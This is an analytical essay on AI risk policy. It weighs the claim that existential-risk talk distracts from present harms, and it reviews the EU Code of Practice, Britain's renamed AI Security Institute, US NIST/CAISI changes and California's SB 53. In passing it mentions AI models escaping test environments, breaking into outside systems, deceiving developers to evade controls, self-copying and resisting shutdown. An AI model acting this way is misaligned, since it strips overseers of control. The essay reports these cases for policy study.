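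*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from June 2023, describes two ways that talk of AI doom might do harm. If politicians believe that AI will be all-powerful, they will want their own country to have it first, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The talk of doom also lets a small and rather similar group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. This is a stronger argument than the claim that people can only fear one thing at a time. It is about who gets invitations, grants and committee seats, so it would hold even if every voter and minister cared deeply about bias.

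*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques the distraction argument step by step. Talk of existential risk and investment in AI rose together, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Investors saw a product that worked, and the rush to build more like it made people worry about where it would lead. The paper also notes that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms because those damage their brands. But it concedes that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract governments from present harms.

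These objections weaken the argument about investment more than the one about influence. The complaint about the Bletchley guest list, for example, holds regardless of what caused the AI boom.

*Big bang, low bar* gives Nature's editors a different reply, defending attention to unlikely disasters on the grounds that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Calling existential risk hypothetical therefore doesn't settle how much attention it deserves. But this principle alone can't determine how to divide a budget, because a government also has to compare what it could do about each risk.

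Some critics are more moderate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that powerful AI brings long-term risks. They object to basing policy on abstractions about superintelligence and want governments to concentrate on accountability. Britain's House of Lords has said that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but one of its committees also said that nobody can rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports those views, finds both sides too focused on rich countries. Its example is the misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models.

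### What three experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Studies 1 and 3 recruited 3,000 and 4,800 Americans, and Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times.

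Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted p-value corrects for the researchers testing 69 hypotheses, since some would look significant by chance.

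| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
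| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, at least on the five-point scale, and mostly had no clear effect on their concern about immediate harms. In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

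The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is what we would expect if the distraction charge were true and which narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after adjustment. The drop did not reappear in Study 3. The published effect in that study and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop as large as 0.42 implausible for its participants. Study 3 was bigger and had each person rate more statements, which are good reasons to trust it more, but it wasn't an exact repeat because it included no Britons.

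The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That is a fair summary of the experiments, but they can't support the stronger conclusion in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

A survey participant can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a ministry with ten posts to fill has to divide them between the two. The participants also read five headlines once, while officials hear from the same lobbyists and advisers for years. The ratings don't measure whom a minister invites or which research gets a grant, and those were the harms Nature's editors had in mind. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) still calls the question contested. It counts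 the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

The experiments provide even less evidence about merging. No group read a mixture of headlines, so the results don't show whether a text on both bias and loss of control leaves people less worried about loss of control than a text on loss of control alone. It would be easy to add such a group.

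Other evidence suggests that catastrophic risk attracts little public attention on its own. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Messages about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. If so, campaigners against catastrophic risk might gain from having it listed alongside unemployment.

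### Can work on one risk help with another?

Both charges assume that attention to one risk takes attention from the other. Several researchers dispute this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people who worry about the long term should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these could shape what is possible later. They add that people who work on privacy or bias could use the other group's forecasting and contingency plans. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, likewise urged the two camps to stop debating and look for work that serves both. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wrote in TIME in 2023 that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

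The risks may also share causes. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), present systems can make other existential risks worse without escaping control. For instance, disinformation could leave a country unable to agree on how to fight an engineered pandemic. The paper presents this as a first step and does not estimate the size of these effects.

The division into camps comes from loose labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These don't always go together. A biased program that exists today could entrench inequality for generations, which makes it near-term in one sense and long-term in another.

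Prunkl and Whittlestone show how the labels can also hide what people disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. They actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

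Experts' concerns don't divide neatly into present harms and catastrophic risks either. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel for its top three concerns, 23.5% of the experts chose centralization of power, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Centralization of power could fit either category, since it is already under way and could become catastrophic.

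None of this shows that a given remedy works for more than one risk. The usual candidates are testing, incident reporting and liability, and they differ in how widely they apply. The same legal right to examine a model can be used to test for any risk, but different risks mostly need different tests. For example, comparing a model's error rates for men and women doesn't show whether it would resist being shut down.

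Incident reporting transfers fairly well between ordinary harms and catastrophic risks. If a law required developers to report any case in which a model caused serious harm or came close, the office receiving the reports would need secure channels, protection for employees who speak up, and engineers who can reconstruct what a model did. These needs would be the same whether the model wrongly refused people loans or escaped a test environment. Ordinary cases would also give the staff practice, which matters because they can't wait for a catastrophe to learn from. The main gap is in detecting bias, because each decision a biased program makes may look reasonable, and the pattern may appear only across thousands of them. The office would therefore need statistics as well as reports of single events.

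Liability transfers badly. It works by making a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives the company a reason to prevent it. But no company can pay more than it owns:

expected payment = p × min(H, W)

Here p is the chance of the harm, H is its cost and W is what the company is worth. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion. If its lending software has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of unlawful discrimination, the expected harm and the expected payment are both $5 million. If its most advanced model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the expected payment is only $10 million, because the company would be bankrupt after paying $100 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a reason to spend only about 1% of what preventing the damage would be worth to everyone else.

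A company has less reason to prevent a harm if the damages would exceed what it could pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Making it easier to sue over biased loans would not give a company more reason to prevent a catastrophe it couldn't pay for. Legislators who want liability to deter catastrophes have to write separate rules, such as penalties for near misses, set at amounts a company can still pay.

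## When a category carries duties, money or staff

Legislators who want separate rules for catastrophic risk have to define it, and every harm they include creates work for somebody. In its rules for the most advanced AI models, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls at least 20 working days an appropriate time for testing a model, for most risks and methods. The testers should have a relevant doctorate or comparable experience, and they need enough computing power to repeat long tests. If bias were added to the Code's compulsory list, every company that follows the Code would have to run another round of such tests.

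Governments also use categories to divide up staff and money. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, 90 working on catastrophic risk and 10 on bias, and the government removes bias from its remit. If the 10 switch to catastrophic risk, that work gains 10 people. If they lose their jobs, catastrophic risk's share of the staff rises from 90% to 100%, but nobody new works on it. If they carry on their work under another heading, only the label has changed. The "Super Intelligence" order of 2026 was mostly a change of label, since it renamed AI but kept the legal definition. We need budgets, staff lists or at least published work from before and after a change to tell these outcomes apart.

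### The EU's compulsory and optional risks

Under the AI Act, a "systemic risk" must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

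The Act's preamble lists weapons, loss of control, harmful bias and disinformation in one long passage, without ranking them. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice that would turn this passage into instructions. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or in some other way.

The experts' first draft, from November 2024, had six compulsory risks. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which they finished that December, had five. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had four, as does the final version.

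| Risk | First draft, Nov. 2024 | Second draft, Dec. 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
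| AI that automates AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | Open question | Companies must consider it | Optional | Example to draw on |

In the third draft, the experts moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". They wrote that the harms they had moved were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and EU laws on data protection and online platforms dealt with them better. They also wanted the compulsory list to contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A bank can discriminate with a simple scoring program, whereas only a very capable model could get out of its developer's control.

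The experts did not apply this test very evenly. People ran manipulation campaigns long before general-purpose AI, but manipulation stayed compulsory, with a definition focused on what advanced models add, such as persuasion over a long conversation. The experts could have defined discrimination in a similar way, since they had pointed out in the second draft that one biased model could pass its bias on to many products built on it. Relying on other laws also had a drawback, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software did not yet apply, and the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

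Within weeks, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act told the Commission that a hierarchy of systemic risks contradicted the law, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex. Fortune (2025) reported that they feared the Commission would weaken the Act in "dangerous, undemocratic" ways while American AI companies were lobbying harder against parts of it.

In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups wrote that the third draft would let a company choose which risks to fundamental rights it examined, instead of requiring it to look for them. They said outside assessors would then check only the risks the company had chosen, and businesses that built products on the model might learn nothing about the others.

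Defenders of the change said that the shorter list matched safety frameworks many companies already used. The groups replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, so the Code would have the same gaps. Defenders also argued that discrimination arises when a business puts a model to use, and the groups replied that the way a developer trains the model matters too. That reply is hard to dismiss, because a hospital that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it. The groups' legal argument is weaker. They said, correctly, that the Act's definition covers harm to fundamental rights, but the definition also requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

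One of the signatories, The Future Society, also helped organise the 2025 red lines call, which warns of engineered pandemics and loss of control. People can therefore worry about catastrophe and still oppose a list that makes it optional to consider other harms.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, criticized the same draft from the opposite side in *EU AI Act* (2025). It wanted only the cyberattack category to stay compulsory. It argued that there was no scientifically agreed way to test for biological risk, manipulation or loss of control, so large companies could produce something that looked like a test while small developers could not. It called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Models have since broken into real outside systems during security tests, which makes that description harder to defend, though the incidents did not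 provide the agreed tests Hugging Face said were missing.

The final Code is a partial compromise. As CSET explains, companies must always assess the four risks on the compulsory list and must also look for others. Samwald and colleagues set out the search in steps:

1. The company lists risks that its model might pose, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, false content and the concentration of power.
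2. It analyses their causes and characteristics, such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. It decides which of them are systemic, and adds these to the four compulsory risks.

A company therefore has to consider discrimination but, unlike with loss of control, it can stop once it concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, the two co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on implementing and enforcing the Act accepted the final Code as a balance between industry and civil society, despite the pressure on the drafters.

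The groups behind the civil society letter suspected that the experts were shortening the Code to get as many companies as possible to sign. If so, the experts expected a narrower list to widen the coalition, the opposite of the coalition claim. The companies' responses are ambiguous evidence. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, while Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Dividing the Code into chapters therefore gained at least one signature for the rules on catastrophic risk, though nobody knows whether xAI would still have signed if testing for discrimination had been compulsory.

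The move also did not bring tougher duties for the risks that stayed compulsory. In the European Commission's third draft, the experts replaced a fixed six-month cycle for retesting models with more flexible triggers. They also stopped asking companies to define risk levels on a scale comparable across companies. However, they described loss of control in more detail and kept the duty to define risk levels for the four compulsory risks, while making it optional for the rest. A company with a fixed testing budget would have more to spend on the four if it skipped discrimination, but the Code doesn't require companies to publish what they spend on each.

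The regulator's resources are just as unclear. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and its whole team for the Act to 200. They didn't say how many people already worked there, so we can't tell from the statement how large an increase this would be. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its duties, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold. If the Commission left the threshold alone, its staff could have far more models to supervise even if the list of risks stayed the same.

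### From AI safety to AI security in Britain

The experts in Brussels cited Britain's institute as a model for hiring because it paid technical staff unusually well and recruited from leading AI companies. By then, the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, a change the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced on February 14, 2025.

Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle's department would handle bias through other programmes, including a competition that funds ways to reduce discrimination. By this account, the government moved the work on bias elsewhere rather than ending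 it, but the letter has no funding figures for the other programmes.

Officials played down the change. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to Meyer (2025). But Meyer also recalled that the original institute had focused partly on misinformation and bias. Both accounts fit the public record fairly well.

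| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of work | Misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, safeguards | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, risks from the models themselves |
| Published research | Tests of five models for help with cyberattacks, knowledge of chemistry and biology, ability to act alone, and resistance to attempts to remove safeguards (May 2024) | A test of whether models could copy themselves without permission (April 2025), a study of political persuasion (July 2025) |
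| Teams | A team on effects on society, among others | A new team on criminal misuse |
| Money | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute (2023) | A £15 million fund for alignment research, with outside partners (July 2025) |

Bias was in the institute's remit before 2025, but the tests published in May 2024 did not cover it, so dropping it may have freed few people for other work. The institute also kept some research on society's problems. In its persuasion study, almost 77,000 people in Britain talked about politics with AI models, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This subject is close to disinformation, which the institute might have been expected to stop studying when its name changed.

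The self-copying test bears directly on loss of control, as does the alignment fund, which pays for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund is the clearest sign of new money for catastrophic risk after the change, but the change may not have produced the money. The institute already studied autonomous systems under its old name, and the growing capability of models was reason enough to spend more. The fund's partners included Amazon and Anthropic, so some of the support came from outside the government.

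The government took one everyday harm out of the institute's remit but gave more prominence to others. The new team works with the Home Office on crime, and most fraud and sexual abuse, though terrible for the victims, is far smaller in scale than a catastrophe. "Security" is also an umbrella label. A month after Kyle had put child sexual abuse among the British institute's main concerns, the experts in Brussels made the same subject optional for companies.

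The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a different worry, that "security" usually implies an attacker. An AI system could escape human control without one, so a strict reading of the new name would exclude that risk. Kyle's letter suggests that the government did not read the name so strictly. Citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

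Others objected to the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took it as a sign of growing interest in using frontier AI for military purposes, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses of their own. If the UK institute's staff spent their time helping the armed forces adopt AI, it could keep its budget and do less to prevent catastrophe. Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what advanced AI can do in sciences with both peaceful and military uses, which would be useful for studying bioweapons.

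Kyle's letter gives no budget or staff numbers. Measuring the effect of the change would require the government to publish how many people worked on bias, crime, weapons and loss of control at different times, for example in January 2025 and January 2026. Without those figures, the record shows only that bias lost its place, while catastrophic risk kept its place and later gained at least one new fund.

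### Deleted words and a renamed institute in the United States

In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a profile for generative AI to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Generative AI makes text, images or other content. The profile covers twelve risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning confident false statements
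- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system
- information integrity, which includes misinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with parts and data from other suppliers

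NIST's profile lists weapons first because the list is alphabetical. It describes each risk separately and links more than 200 suggested actions to the risks they address, so a company can look up what to do about one of them. Loss of control, the most extreme danger, has no entry because NIST included only risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The same rule would have excluded it from a shorter list too.

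A year later the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told NIST to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The stated aim was to protect free speech and ensure that the government bought objective AI. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the main framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The generative AI profile, however, discusses it at length.

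The framework mentions diversity, equity and inclusion mostly in advice on who should help manage an organisation's AI risks. Removing that advice could change who helps a company look for problems. It would not stop the company from testing for bias, a separate subject in the framework that the plan did not direct NIST to delete. Federal laws against discrimination would also still apply.

Editing a voluntary document can have legal effects. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds and fixes its own violation can cite substantial compliance with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile in its defence. If NIST removed a risk from the profile, a company could ignore that risk and still comply with the profile. However, the instruction in the Action Plan named only the main framework, so NIST could follow it exactly without changing the profile.

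Deleting risks from the framework would not by itself add duties, money or staff for work on catastrophic risk. The White House supported that work in other parts of the plan, where it recommended testing whether frontier models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, screening orders of synthetic DNA, and researching how to control AI systems. Officials could have adopted those measures without changing the framework, and there is no sign that the deletions freed up resources for them.

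In June 2025 the Commerce Department had also renamed the institute that would do much of the testing. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. He said it would also look for hidden dangers in foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

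Much of that was not new. In 2024 the old institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had worked with its British counterpart to test an Anthropic model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. But the change went beyond the name. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST, in a new agreement sent to the institute's outside partners, had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

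The government soon returned to misinformation under another name. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It measured how easily attackers could hijack the models, and it also reported that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models used for comparison. A count of the word "misinformation" in official texts would miss this work, although CAISI had measured false political content. The government had narrowed the subject to a foreign rival's models and given a new justification for studying it.

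Lutnick's emphasis on "demonstrable" risks leaves it unclear whether loss of control counts. The Action Plan supports research on controlling AI, but its main tasks for CAISI concern weapons, cyberattacks and foreign systems. An official could reasonably consider it a demonstrable risk that a model deceives its testers, but too speculative that a model permanently escapes human control.

The budget doesn't show which risks got priority. For 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the original institute but didn't divide the sum by risk. A larger budget in a later year could pay for tests for bioweapons risks, comparisons of American and Chinese models, or work on technical standards. A staff count would have the same weakness unless it listed people's projects. That leaves the published work, which is better evidence that work on misuse continued than that work on loss of control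 increased.

### California's threshold of harm

SB 53 is different because California added it without removing anything from an existing list or institute. The law, in force since January 2026, covers only catastrophic risk and gives developers of frontier models new duties. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

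The law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident involving a kind of conduct that the law lists. Some very large harms therefore fall outside it. If ten separate attacks, each with an AI-designed poison, killed 40 people apiece, 400 people would die, but no single attack would pass the threshold. A lending program that wrongly cost a million families $2,000 each would do $2 billion of damage, but it would also fall outside the definition because it is neither a single incident nor a listed kind of conduct.

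Part of the law also covers incidents below the threshold. Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts as such an incident if it causes any death or bodily injury, even if it does not harm more than 50 people. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Regulators can therefore learn from smaller failures as well as catastrophes.

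California's threshold and the EU's also lead companies to test for different things. The EU starts from what advanced models can do and requires companies to test for large-scale manipulation. Under California's SB 53, a campaign that misled ten million voters would not count as a catastrophic risk unless it also met the conditions on deaths or property damage. Both cover loss of control, but California counts it only if the model could cause a set amount of harm after escaping control.

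California passed SB 53 without abandoning its work on bias. Since October 2025, separate civil rights rules have covered discrimination by automated systems in hiring and other employment decisions, and the state has also passed a law on companion chatbots. Of the four cases, SB 53 therefore best supports the view that separating catastrophic risk can add duties without taking protection away from anyone else. However, California might have passed a broader law with the same duties on catastrophic risk, and nobody can observe what that law would have achieved.

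A narrow subject did not guarantee strong duties. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also dealt mainly with very large harms. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their own plans, follow them and report what goes wrong. Neither bill listed bias or disinformation, but opposition from companies and the governor's worry about slowing a local industry were enough to weaken the demands.

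It is also unclear how much public money supports the law. SB 53 gave the Office of Emergency Services new reports to read but appropriated no money for the work. The office might hire engineers who understand frontier models, or give the reports to staff who already handle floods and wildfires. Companies pay for their own assessments, and the law doesn't require them to publish the cost or the number of staff involved. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents reported to it, with the companies' names removed. The summary will show how often developers report incidents, but not how many people read the reports or whether a developer hired anyone to prevent further incidents.
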